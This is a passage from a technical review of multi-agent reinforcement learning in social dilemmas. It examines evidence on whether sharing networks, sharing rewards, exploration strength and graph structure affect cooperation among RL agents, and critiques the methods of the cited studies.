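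These players have no memory, so valuing future rewards gives them no strategic reason to cooperate, but the discount factor still affects how their values change. In Goll and colleagues' model of the average updates, the only resting point has each player cooperating about 23% of the time. All pairs eventually reach it if the discount factor is below about 0.75. Above that, any difference between the two players, however small, grows into lasting oscillations.

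Goll and colleagues modelled two players who start with identical values, the nearest equivalent to a shared table, though they did not test a shared table itself. In the model, such players stay identical, and with a discount factor of 0.8 they do not oscillate. A pair that starts at 90% cooperation stays near mutual cooperation for at least two million rounds, then declines to 23%. (The decline is complete after 40 million rounds according to a figure caption, but after four billion according to the text.) Sharing a table should therefore prevent oscillations in this game, but not the eventual decline in cooperation.

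## Gridworld dilemmas trained with separate and with shared networks

A player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates or defects with a single move. Cooperation takes many moves in a gridworld, a simple video game on a map of squares where agents have to walk, aim and wait. Agents therefore have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) named these games sequential social dilemmas in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and trained pairs of agents on two of them. Each agent had its own deep Q-network and treated the other as part of the environment. Researchers still use similar designs. For example, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) trains independent DQN agents with separate replay buffers on two later gridworld dilemmas.

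### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed time. The players can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice disappears from the map for a while, which leaves all the apples to the other player. Firing earns nothing directly. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection and measured it as the number of beam actions divided by the time both players were on the map.

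In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection, so cooperation is measured by the average number of wolves per capture. Some pairs learned to cooperate by meeting first and then hunting together, while in others the wolf that found the prey learned to wait for its partner before capturing it.

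The experimenters also estimated payoffs, because calling a policy "aggressive" does not make the game a dilemma. They took policies from settings that produced cooperation and settings that produced defection, paired them in every combination, and used the average returns as R, P, S and T. The game counts as a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives to defect. These are greed (T > R, so exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation) and fear (P > S, so mutual defection beats being exploited).

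Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets no such time, so mutual defection yields more reward than being exploited. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, games of chicken or stag hunts, depending on the capture radius and the reward for hunting together.

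### What made the agents defect

In Gathering, after 40 million training steps, agents fired much more often if apples grew back slowly or if players who were hit were removed for a long time. Agents were fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. In Wolfpack, a larger capture radius and a larger reward for joint captures both led to more cooperation.

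Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners instead of the environment:

| Change to each learner | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger replay buffer (1,000,000 transitions instead of 100,000) | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The discount factor has the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where valuing the future makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, patience favors aggression because a player that spends time aiming now collects more apples later, once its rival is gone. Patient agents stayed peaceful only when apples were very abundant, because a single player could not have collected them all. This explanation does not cover Wolfpack, and Leibo and colleagues offer no separate one.

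They attribute the effect of the larger buffer to more experience of the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, this experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, defection is harder because it means hitting a moving rival, whereas collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other player does. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because wolves hunting together have to coordinate, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner. A payoff matrix cannot capture this difference, since both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

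This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two games and two network sizes, and the experimenters did not separately measure how hard each behaviour is to learn. They could have done so by training an agent on each behaviour against a fixed opponent and recording how long it took.

The result also gives a reason to doubt that sharing a network affects cooperation the same way in every gridworld. A network that learns from both players' experience might learn difficult behaviour sooner, which would increase defection in Gathering and reduce it in Wolfpack. But in Gathering, the extra experience might also help agents dodge, as the larger buffer did, which would reduce defection. Leibo and colleagues did not test any of this, although sharing would have been easy to set up. Each player sees itself in blue and its opponent in red, so one network could have played either side.

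### The comparison in SocialJax

Guo, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, did compare shared and separate networks. Their software runs gridworld dilemmas and the learning algorithms together on a graphics processor, and it trains agents at least 50 times faster than the open-source code for Melting Pot, an older collection of such games. The first version of *SocialJax* had six games. The revised version, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has nine, with two to seven agents each. Four of them give an idea of the range:

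- **Coins:** Two players earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2.
- **Commons Harvest:** Apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. A patch with no apples left never recovers. (The game has three versions with different maps.)
- **Clean Up:** Apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning it earns nothing, so each agent would rather leave the work to others.
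- **Coop Mining:** An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold pays 8 to each participant, but two to four agents have to mine it together within three steps.

The agents learned by independent PPO, either sharing one network or each using its own. Guo and colleagues report that the learning curves were "essentially identical" and the training times indistinguishable. If that is right, sharing a network made no difference to cooperation in any of the nine games.

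### Why PPO might hide an effect of sharing

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns action probabilities directly instead of Q-values. The agents play for a while with their current policy. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. A second estimator, the critic, supplies the expectation. To prevent sudden jumps, PPO removes the incentive to push an action's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction (20% in SocialJax) since the data was collected. After a few passes, the algorithm discards the data and the agents play again.

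Lee and colleagues class PPO as on-policy and DQN as off-policy. DQN keeps training on old transitions from its replay buffer. When all the agents change together, as they do with a shared network, these old transitions can make cooperation look better than it is. PPO has no replay buffer and largely avoids this problem.

PPO is a policy-gradient method, and the theory by Vadori and colleagues gives little reason to expect that sharing a network would make such agents cooperate more. A null result with PPO is therefore roughly what the theory predicts, and it doesn't show whether sharing affects cooperation with DQN.

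The amount of data may matter too. In the settings listed for Clean Up, 256 copies of the game run in parallel for 1,000 steps before each round of updates. An agent with its own network gets 256,000 new transitions per round, and a network shared by seven agents gets almost 1.8 million. Training lasts nearly 1,200 rounds. With that much experience for every agent, the extra data, which is the main practical advantage of sharing, may make no difference. It could help more in shorter experiments. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), for example, trains agents in Clean Up for 5 million steps, a sixtieth of the 300 million in SocialJax.

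### How strong is the null result?

Little published evidence supports the null result. Guo and colleagues cite a figure in support, but its caption describes common and individual rewards and doesn't mention shared or separate networks. The figure may show the runs with separate networks, for comparison with the main figure, which is labelled as using shared parameters, but the caption doesn't make this clear.

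A second problem is that the listed settings for Clean Up specify a single random seed, meaning one training run from one set of random starting values. If the comparison used these settings, ordinary variation between runs could easily have hidden a moderate effect of sharing. Training times are also reported inconsistently, with sharing described as faster in the main text but no different in the appendix.

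The reward scheme also matters. By default, SocialJax uses individual reward, which gives each agent only what it earns. The alternative is common reward, which gives every agent the group's total. The next set of results shows that neither is ideal for detecting an effect of sharing a network.

### Sharing rewards in the same games

Sharing rewards had a far larger effect than sharing weights. Guo and colleagues used reward exchange, a method from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), in which each agent gives up part of its reward and receives part of the others' rewards. At a ratio of 0, agents keep everything they earn. At a ratio of 1, they all receive the same common reward. The table gives the mean return in each game, with the standard deviation:

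| Game | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
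| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 |

In Clean Up, agents with individual rewards earned nothing, because the river stayed dirty and no apples grew. At a ratio of 0.5, they earned 1,780. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the return rose from 67 with individual reward to 420 with common reward. Guo and colleagues do not state how many runs these averages cover, but differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

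The amount of exchange that agents needed varied a lot. In Coop Mining, a ratio of 0.25 was enough to come within 5% of the best result. Agents needed a fully common reward on the open Harvest map, but 0.75 was enough on the two maps where they can defend separate areas. They also needed a common reward in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple when an agent gives them away. At 0.75, the return there was about a third lower.

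In Clean Up, agents with a common reward earned 970, little more than half of what they earned at a ratio of 0.5, so more reward sharing was not always better. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard for an agent to work out which of its actions helped, and lets it collect rewards while others do the work. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent still gains more from an apple it picks itself, so its reward is more clearly connected to its actions.

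Social value orientation, another method in the same suite, gives similar results. Each agent has a target balance between its own reward and the others' rewards, written as an angle from 0° (entirely selfish) to 90° (entirely altruistic). The return in Clean Up was 0.02 at 0°, about 51 at 45° and about 1,411 at 90°.

### What the reward results imply for the network comparison

The main training curves for independent PPO come from agents with shared parameters, and sharing is the default in the published settings. The seven agents that failed in Clean Up therefore probably used one network. Sharing weights did not lead any of them to clean the river for the others' benefit, but changing the rewards did.

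In Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained with common reward, as cooperators, with agents trained with individual reward, as defectors, and compared their earnings. They found that an agent does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, but by defecting if some of the others defect. Restraint could therefore last even among selfish agents if they all learned it. Selfish agents with a shared network still ended up at 67, far below the 420 that they could reach with a common reward, even though a shared network changes all the agents at once and so might be expected to help them learn restraint together.

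The table also shows a weakness in the comparison between shared and separate networks. If selfish agents earn 0 in Clean Up with either design, their learning curves will be identical, but only because neither can do worse. The comparison could have detected an increase in cooperation there, but not a decrease. With common reward, the agents' interests no longer conflict, so the comparison doesn't test cooperation in a dilemma.

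Games where selfish agents do moderately well are the most useful for comparing shared and separate networks, because sharing could have moved the return noticeably in either direction. Selfish agents earned 446 in Coop Mining, where the best result was 741, and 232 in Mushrooms, where the best was 415. Similar curves in these games are better evidence that sharing makes little difference, though only for PPO and with an uncertain number of runs.

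Commons Harvest could provide a more sensitive test with fewer players. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, all five training runs maintained good results with two to four players, but performance collapsed with five to seven. An experimenter could compare shared and separate networks with four or five players, near the point where cooperation fails, because a small effect there might change the outcome.

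The SocialJax result is reasonable evidence that sharing a network is not enough to make selfish PPO agents cooperate in these dilemmas, but weak evidence that sharing has no effect.

### Comparisons that change the network and the rewards together

Sharing can also distort experiments on other questions. In *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method called altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA). It changes the agents' weights in the direction that improves the group's result, plus a correction that accounts for each agent's own interest. They tested it on five-agent versions of Clean Up and Harvest, with three runs per method. The main selfish baseline trained each agent on its own reward alone. In Clean Up, AgA achieved a total reward of about 105, roughly 56% more than the next best method.

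In these two games, however, the agents in the selfish baseline had separate policy networks, while the agents in every other method shared one. When the baseline does worse, the cause could be its selfish objective, its separate networks or both. The gap between the baseline and the other methods therefore can't all be attributed to caring about the group, which is how such charts are commonly read. The main claim for AgA is largely unaffected, because AgA can be compared with other methods that also shared a network.

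It is hard to tell how much this matters in Clean Up and Harvest. The SocialJax comparison suggests that the network design makes little difference, but Li and colleagues trained for only 10 to 20 million steps, and the extra data from sharing could be more useful in such short training. A few additional runs of a selfish baseline with a shared network would have settled the question.

The same issue arises in the largest test, a StarCraft battle in which ten units fight on one side but each receives a reward for the damage it does and a penalty if it dies. The selfish agents again had separate networks, and they learned by independent PPO. The agents trained on the collective objective shared one network and learned by MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic can use information from all the agents during training. The baseline therefore differs from the alternatives in objective, network sharing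 and algorithm. Sharing alone made a large difference on some of the harder maps in the earlier StarCraft comparison, so it could account for a large part of the gap here.

Li and colleagues' simplest experiment uses no neural networks, so network sharing cannot affect the results. Each of two players has a budget of 1 and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Together they earn 2 if neither contributes and 3 if both contribute everything. Over 50 runs, joint earnings averaged 2.32 for players who followed their own interests, 2.81 for players who followed the group's interest, and 2.90 for players trained with AgA. Changing the objective therefore raised joint earnings without a change in network design.

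### Refusing to share on principle

Some researchers avoid shared networks in dilemma studies. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied agents that can reward and punish each other in Clean Up and Harvest. They kept the agents' Q-networks separate because, in studies of social dilemmas, agents "learn independently". *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also uses a separate policy and critic for every agent.

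There is a good case for this if the aim is to model how self-interested individuals come to cooperate. People who compete for fish or water do not normally learn from one another's private experience, and a change in one person's judgement does not automatically change everyone else's. The case is weaker if the aim is to predict the behaviour of agents that a single developer trains together, because those agents may well share a network. The principle concerns which situation an experiment should represent, and does not establish that sharing changes the results.

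Dong and colleagues gave each agent its own Q-network and its own rewards, but all the agents shared the network that turns images of the game into features for the Q-networks. This shared network was small, with one convolutional layer and a layer of 32 units, but it was trained along with everything else. When one agent's experience changed it, the inputs to every other agent's Q-network changed as well.

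## One network for 900 agents on a lattice

The gridworld comparison of shared and separate networks used PPO. Weng and Lee studied deep Q-learning in a prisoner's dilemma where the whole population shared one network and one replay buffer. Their main finding is that the more a population with a shared network explores during training, the less it cooperates afterwards.

### The lattice and the learner

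The 900 agents occupy a 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around, so every agent has four neighbours. At each step, an agent chooses one move and plays it against all four. Its reward is the mean of the four payoffs. With a dilemma strength of 0.25, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns (3 − 0.25)/4 = 0.6875. A defector with the same neighbours earns 3 × 1.25/4 = 0.9375.

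In the network's five inputs, the last moves of the four neighbours and the agent itself, 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection. The inputs contain nothing about earlier moves, the stage of training or the current temperature. The single hidden layer has 96 rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input. The other settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rule | Double DQN with five-step returns, or one-step where five are unavailable |
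| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.0001, weight decay 0.0001 |
| Loss | Huber (squared for small errors, linear for large ones), gradient norm clipped at 0.5 |
| Replay buffer and batch | 90,000 and 256 transitions |
| Target network | Refreshed every 2,000 steps |
| Training | 95,000 steps of softmax exploration, with a falling temperature |
| Evaluation | 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10, without learning |
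| Dilemma strength | 0.10 to 0.40, with D_r = D_g |
| Repetitions | 30 random seeds per setting |

The cooperation level is the share of cooperative moves among the 4.5 million that the population makes during evaluation, averaged over the 30 runs.

A five-step return adds up five actual rewards before adding the target network's estimate. The number of steps matters because the target network is refreshed only 47 times in a run. If values start near 0, an agent that earns 1 at every step can learn a value of about 91 by the end of the run, when the true value is 100. With one-step targets, it would reach about 38.

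The drawback is that four of the five rewards depend on the agent's own later moves, which it makes at the training temperature. If an agent cooperates and then defects at random, the consequences of the defection count towards the value of the earlier cooperation. Exploration therefore changes the learned values directly, as well as through the neighbours' behaviour. One-step Q-learning avoids this direct effect by assuming that the agent takes the best action next.

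Much of the data that sharing provides also goes unused. If the program trains on one batch per step, as the published pseudocode suggests, it draws about 24 million transitions from the 85.5 million that the agents generate, so roughly three quarters of those generated never enter a batch.

### How B measures exploration

The temperature falls linearly during training, and Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by its exploration strength B, the mean temperature over the first half of the decline. B therefore equals three quarters of the starting temperature plus one quarter of the final one. For example, if the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1, it is 0.55 halfway through, and B is the average of 1.0 and 0.55, which is 0.775.

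Very different schedules can have the same B, and Weng and Lee do not list the start and end temperatures behind each value. Some possible schedules are:

| Start | End | B | Training steps below a temperature of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.233 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 71,250 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 23,750 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 10,556 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.775 | 0 |

The last column shows a problem with using B as a measure of early exploration. The temperature declines over all 95,000 training steps, so there is no training at a constant low temperature afterwards. If every schedule ended at 0.1, populations with a high B would have explored more at the start but would also have had much less time to learn while their neighbours behaved predictably. Either could reduce cooperation. Another 100,000 training steps at the final temperature would help to distinguish these two explanations. If cooperation recovered,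 the populations had stopped learning too early.

### Cooperation falls as exploration rises

Weng and Lee mapped the cooperation level over a grid of exploration strengths (B) and dilemma strengths. Cooperation falls as either increases. It stays high even in the stronger dilemmas when B is low, but drops quickly as the dilemma gets stronger when B is higher. The low-cooperation settings form one continuous region with smooth edges, so a few unlucky runs probably didn't produce the pattern.

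They then used the map to find a collapse threshold for each B, the largest tested dilemma strength at which cooperation stays above 0.55. For the shared network, this threshold falls steadily as B rises, and for some values of B it lies outside the tested range of 0.10 to 0.40. With ten networks, the threshold partly recovers at high B, though it is defined by a different criterion.

"Collapse" is a strong word for crossing this threshold. Agents that chose by tossing a coin would score 0.50, so a population just above the threshold cooperates only slightly more often than chance. Weng and Lee also compare the thresholds to phase transitions, but a smooth decline would also cross any chosen threshold at some point. The map is better evidence than the thresholds, and it shows a gradual loss of cooperation.

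Part of the loss would be expected with any learners that rely on reciprocity. An agent that defects once gains D, the dilemma strength, and loses from this only if its neighbours respond. Counting only the next round, defecting leaves the agent worse off if it lowers each neighbour's probability of cooperating by more than D/(0.99(1 + D)). This threshold is about 9 percentage points at a dilemma strength of 0.10, 20 points at 0.25 and 29 points at 0.40.

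High temperatures make it harder for softmax neighbours to respond this strongly. For a neighbour to become 20 percentage points less likely to cooperate after seeing one extra defection, its Q-value for cooperating, relative to defecting, has to drop by at least 0.08 at a temperature of 0.1 and by more than 0.6 at 0.775. Strong dilemmas need strong responses, and high temperatures weaken those responses, which would explain why the two factors harm cooperation more together. But this argument does not depend on a shared network, because 900 agents with separate networks would have the same difficulty at the same temperatures.

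Without reciprocity, more exploration should increase cooperation. If agents have no memory and ignore future rewards, defection is always worth 0.25 more than cooperation in the example game. Softmax agents then cooperate in about 8% of their moves at a temperature of 0.1 and 42% at 0.775, because more randomness brings their choices closer to an even split. The decline in cooperation on the lattice is therefore a sign that agents trained with little exploration had learned to make cooperation depend on what they saw, or at least to overvalue it.

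Exploration can even support cooperation among agents that do take future rewards into account. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied independent actor-critic learners in a prisoner's dilemma where the players' moves also change the environment. An actor-critic learner keeps a policy and adjusts it using separate value estimates. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities, and G the difference between their values. Then z changes at the rate G − ηz, where η is the strength of exploration. The −ηz term pulls the policy back towards even odds, and the policy settles at z = G/η, which is a softmax with temperature η.

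In that game, an intermediate η produced a cooperative equilibrium that the agents reached from any starting policy. Exploration weakened strong preferences for defection, which helped keep the environment prosperous. This made cooperation more valuable to agents that cared enough about the future. The lattice has no such environment to preserve, so the two results don't conflict, and they show that the harm from exploration depends on the game.

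### How robust the decline is

Weng and Lee varied the network size, replay buffer, discount factor, loss function and optimiser, all at a dilemma strength of 0.25, and cooperation fell with B in every case. The changes mostly affected populations that explored little. In those populations, larger buffers increased cooperation, as they did for the separate networks of Leibo and colleagues. The RMSprop optimiser gave low cooperation throughout. The discussion also lists learning rates among the variations, but the appendix contains no such test. On larger lattices, cooperation fell with B in nearly the same way.

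At a temperature of 0.10, agents still make some random moves, which could hide cooperation in the learned values. The appendix therefore checks for the decline under "greedy" evaluation and finds it there too, but describes this evaluation as setting the temperature to 1. Under the softmax rule, that would make agents much more random, and they would cooperate in nearly half their moves unless defection were worth far more than cooperation. The reported fall to low levels of cooperation fits greedy play better, so the description is probably a mistake, but it needs correcting before anyone relies on this check.

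### Four ways of connecting the agents

Weng and Lee also changed who plays whom. (A pattern of connections is called a graph here, to avoid confusion with the neural network.) They kept 900 agents and an average of four neighbours, and fixed the dilemma strength at 0.25:

| Graph | Connections | Cooperation with the shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Four adjacent agents | High up to a B of about 0.2, then falling steadily |
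| Modular regular | Four neighbours each, arranged in communities | Nearly the same as the grid |
| Random regular | Four neighbours each, chosen at random | Nearly the same as the grid |
| Small-world | Local links plus some long-range ones, four on average | Low at every B |

In the detailed results, agents on a random regular graph, which has no spatial structure, cooperated about as much as those on the grid. Only the small-world graph eliminated cooperation. These results contradict the abstract's claim, repeated in the introduction, that spatial structure supports cooperation while "random networks eliminate cooperative regimes".

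Weng and Lee's explanation for the small-world result is also doubtful. They suggest that long-range links mix the population and prevent stable local coordination, but a random regular graph mixes it at least as thoroughly. Two agents are on average 15 steps apart on the grid and only about six apart on a random regular graph of the same size. A small-world graph keeps some local links, which tend to make its paths longer than those of a random regular graph. If mixing destroyed cooperation, cooperation should have been low on the random regular graph too.

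A difference in the number of neighbours is a more likely cause. Every agent in the first three graphs has exactly four neighbours, but small-world graphs are usually made by rewiring some links at random, which leaves some agents with three neighbours and others with five or six. The network has room for exactly four neighbours' moves, and Weng and Lee do not explain how they fit other numbers into it. If the program fills an empty place with 0, for instance, the input is the same as if a cooperating neighbour were there. Rewiring the links while keeping four neighbours per agent would test whether the long-range links themselves matter.

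### Graphs of agents with separate networks

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, gave each of 32 agents its own deep Q-network. On the scale used here, their game has a dilemma strength of 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.99, both the same as in the lattice graph tests. An agent plays one randomly chosen neighbour at a time and sees only that opponent's last move, which may have been against a different agent. Agents explore with a random move 5% of the time and discard their stored transitions after every update.

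After 100,000 rounds on each of 300 graphs, mutual defection was more common on graphs where agents had more neighbours or the average path between agents was shorter. On graphs that linked each pair of agents with a fixed probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when that probability exceeded 0.2. On small-world graphs, mutual defection made up less than 60% of interactions when the average path was longer than 3.5 steps, and could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3.

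Son and colleagues argue that the number of neighbours matters because an agent with more possible opponents less often meets the same strategy several times in a row. This works like a lower discount factor and makes retaliation a weaker threat. In the small-world graphs, however, the average number of neighbours was always four, and they attribute the increase in defection to shorter paths, which let a defecting strategy spread to the whole population sooner. Rewiring also makes the number of neighbours vary between agents, so this evidence for path length is only suggestive.

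Sharing a network could remove the path-length effect. If agents learn separately, a strategy spreads as neighbours adapt to each other, and it has to pass through more agents to cross a grid than a random graph, whereas a single update to a shared network changes the strategy of every agent. That would fit the nearly identical curves that Weng and Lee found on the grid and the random regular graph. This is a conjecture, because neither group ran both designs on the same graphs, and every agent in the lattice study also kept the same four partners throughout.

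Theoretical work on separate learners gives another reason to expect similar results on regular graphs. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen model a large population of softmax Q-learners by tracking the distribution of their Q-values. To keep the equations manageable, they assume that the network beyond a neighbour looks like any agent's surroundings. The average number of neighbours is the only explicit graph property in their equation for the average change in an agent's Q-values. However, their agents can treat neighbours differently because each pair has its own game state.

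Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, prove that memoryless softmax learners settle on a single equilibrium if their temperature exceeds a payoff-dependent number multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. That eigenvalue is exactly 4 if every agent has four neighbours, so the condition is the same for the grid, modular and random regular graphs. The eigenvalue is higher if agents average four neighbours but some have more than others. For the example game with averaged payoffs, the required temperature on a graph with four neighbours per agent is about 2.4. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary here. Defection always has the same advantage for memoryless agents, so they settle at any temperature. The result doesn't cover whether agents cooperate.

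The closest match to the lattice itself is in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, by Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026). They placed 2,500 agents on a wrapped 50 by 50 grid with the same form of payoffs, again averaged over neighbours, but gave each agent its own Q-table. Each agent saw only how many of its neighbours cooperated. The dilemma strength was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the chance of a random move 1%. Over two million rounds, cooperation was highest when agents had about three neighbours. In graphs with a few highly connected agents, cooperation peaked among agents with four neighbours, while the most connected agents almost always defected.

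Even at its best, cooperation was modest. With three neighbours, agents typically cooperated for about six rounds and then defected for about 15, which suggests they cooperated less than a third of the time. The shared network on Weng and Lee's lattice exceeded 55% cooperation in some settings, all at dilemma strengths of 0.1 or more. Sharing a network may not explain the difference, because Weng and Lee's agents also had a higher discount factor, and Ku and colleagues found that lowering theirs to 0.7 nearly eliminated cooperation. Ku and colleagues' agents also couldn't see their own last move, which the Pavlov strategy requires.

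Ku and colleagues attribute the low cooperation with few neighbours to a lack of information. Another possible reason is that reciprocity is impossible for most agents with one neighbour, however much they know. Agents appear to choose their neighbours independently, so there is only a one-in-four chance that the neighbour an agent watches is also watching it.

They argue that agents with many neighbours face too many states to learn about, some of which occur too rarely for an agent to learn good values. A higher learning rate raised cooperation in these cases, which supports the explanation. A shared table would be a stronger test, because all 2,500 agents would then add their experience of each rare state. If too little experience is the problem, sharing should raise cooperation most among agents with many neighbours.

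## Tests of whether the shared representation causes the fall

Weng and Lee attribute the loss of cooperation to the shared network. In their account, each agent's exploration disturbs its neighbours' surroundings, and the disturbances from all 900 agents pass through one replay buffer into one set of weights. The network cannot reconcile the conflicting signals, so its internal features for cooperation and defection become hard to tell apart. The inputs make this worse because they do not include time. Four cooperating neighbours may be a sign of stable cooperation early in training and a chance event among defectors later, but the network must assign both situations the same values.

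This account combines two ideas, pooling and blurring. Pooling means that agents with the same inputs get the same Q-values, learned from every agent's experience. Blurring is a fault in the features of the network's hidden layer. A shared table would pool experience just as thoroughly but has no hidden layer, so showing that pooling did the damage and showing that the features blurred require different evidence.

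### Pictures of the hidden layer

The hidden layer turns each input into 96 numbers, called activations, from which the output layer computes the two Q-values. Weng and Lee recorded the activations for the states that agents met and plotted them with UMAP, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a two-dimensional map. They coloured each point by the agent's move. With little exploration, the cooperative and defecting points occupied partly separate regions. With strong exploration, the points spread out and only sparse patches of cooperative ones remained.

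The colours are a poor guide to the features because the network computes both Q-values from the same activations, before the agent picks a move. Two agents that see the same five digits have identical activations, even if chance makes one cooperate and the other defect. This happens often when the two Q-values are close, so the colours mix even if the hidden layer clearly distinguishes the 32 states.

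The output layer is also linear, so the difference between the two Q-values is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A flat boundary in activation space therefore always separates the states where cooperation has the higher Q-value from those where defection does. Exploration during training can leave states closer to that boundary, but the boundary still separates the two sets.

Weng and Lee also measured how clustered the activations in the maps were. They used k-means clustering to sort the activations into two groups without looking at the agents' moves. For each point, they computed the silhouette score (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The average score rose at intermediate exploration and fell at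 high exploration, while cooperation fell throughout. Weng and Lee interpret the rise as convergence on a regime in which most states have similar, defection-oriented features. They acknowledge that the score measures how clustered the features are and not how well they separate the two moves, which is what the explanation is about.

The score also depends on how often each state occurs, so a change in behaviour alone can raise it. Suppose that the features always copy the five inputs, and that the two clusters differ in one neighbour's last move. If all agents cooperate at random half the time, the average silhouette score is about 0.22. If they cooperate 10% of the time, the same features give about 0.54, because most agents now see nearly the same thing.

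### How much cooperation a small gap allows

At a dilemma strength of 0.25, Weng and Lee measured the action-value gap, which is the absolute difference between the two Q-values, averaged over the agents and the states they met during evaluation. The gap shrank steadily to near zero as B rose, while the average size of the Q-values stayed within a limited range. They reasonably conclude that learning did not diverge. They also conclude that the population had settled into low cooperation, with agents indifferent between the two moves.

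These two descriptions don't fit together, because an indifferent softmax agent cooperates half the time. If defection is worth Δ more than cooperation, the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)), where τ is the temperature:

| Advantage of defection (Δ) | Cooperation at τ = 0.10 | Cooperation at τ = 1 | Cooperation if greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 0.01 | 47.5% | 49.8% | 0% |
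| 0.05 | 37.8% | 48.8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 26.9% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 43.8% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 37.8% | 0% |

The claim fails even if the average hides large gaps in some states. Cooperation falls more slowly as Δ grows, so unequal gaps produce more cooperation than equal gaps with the same average. States where the network prefers cooperation raise cooperation further. At the evaluation temperature of 0.10, a population with an average absolute gap g must therefore cooperate in at least 1/(1 + exp(10g)) of its moves. Cooperation can fall to 25% only if the average gap is at least 0.11, and to 10% only if it is at least 0.22.

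If the gap in value between defecting and cooperating really was close to zero, the agents were choosing between them with nearly equal probability. That would still count as a collapse under Weng and Lee's criterion of 0.55, but the agents would not have learned to defect. If they had learned that their neighbours never respond to their moves, defection would be worth 0.25 more than cooperation, and they would cooperate in 7.6% of moves. A gap well below 0.25 means either that the neighbours' responses nearly cancel the gain from defecting, or that the network has not learned the difference. The second possibility is realistic. A population that cooperates half the time earns 0.5 per step, which adds up to 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. To learn a gap of 0.25, the network would have to detect a difference of 0.5% in the values it is fitting while they are still changing.

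If the stated temperature of 1 for the "greedy" evaluation in the appendix is a mistake, as seems likely, and the agents always took the higher-valued move, its results would be consistent with those of the normal evaluation. An advantage of 0.01 for defection leaves cooperation at 47.5% under the normal evaluation but reduces it to zero under greedy play. The low cooperation in the greedy test might then come from a tiny preference for defection that greedy play exaggerates.

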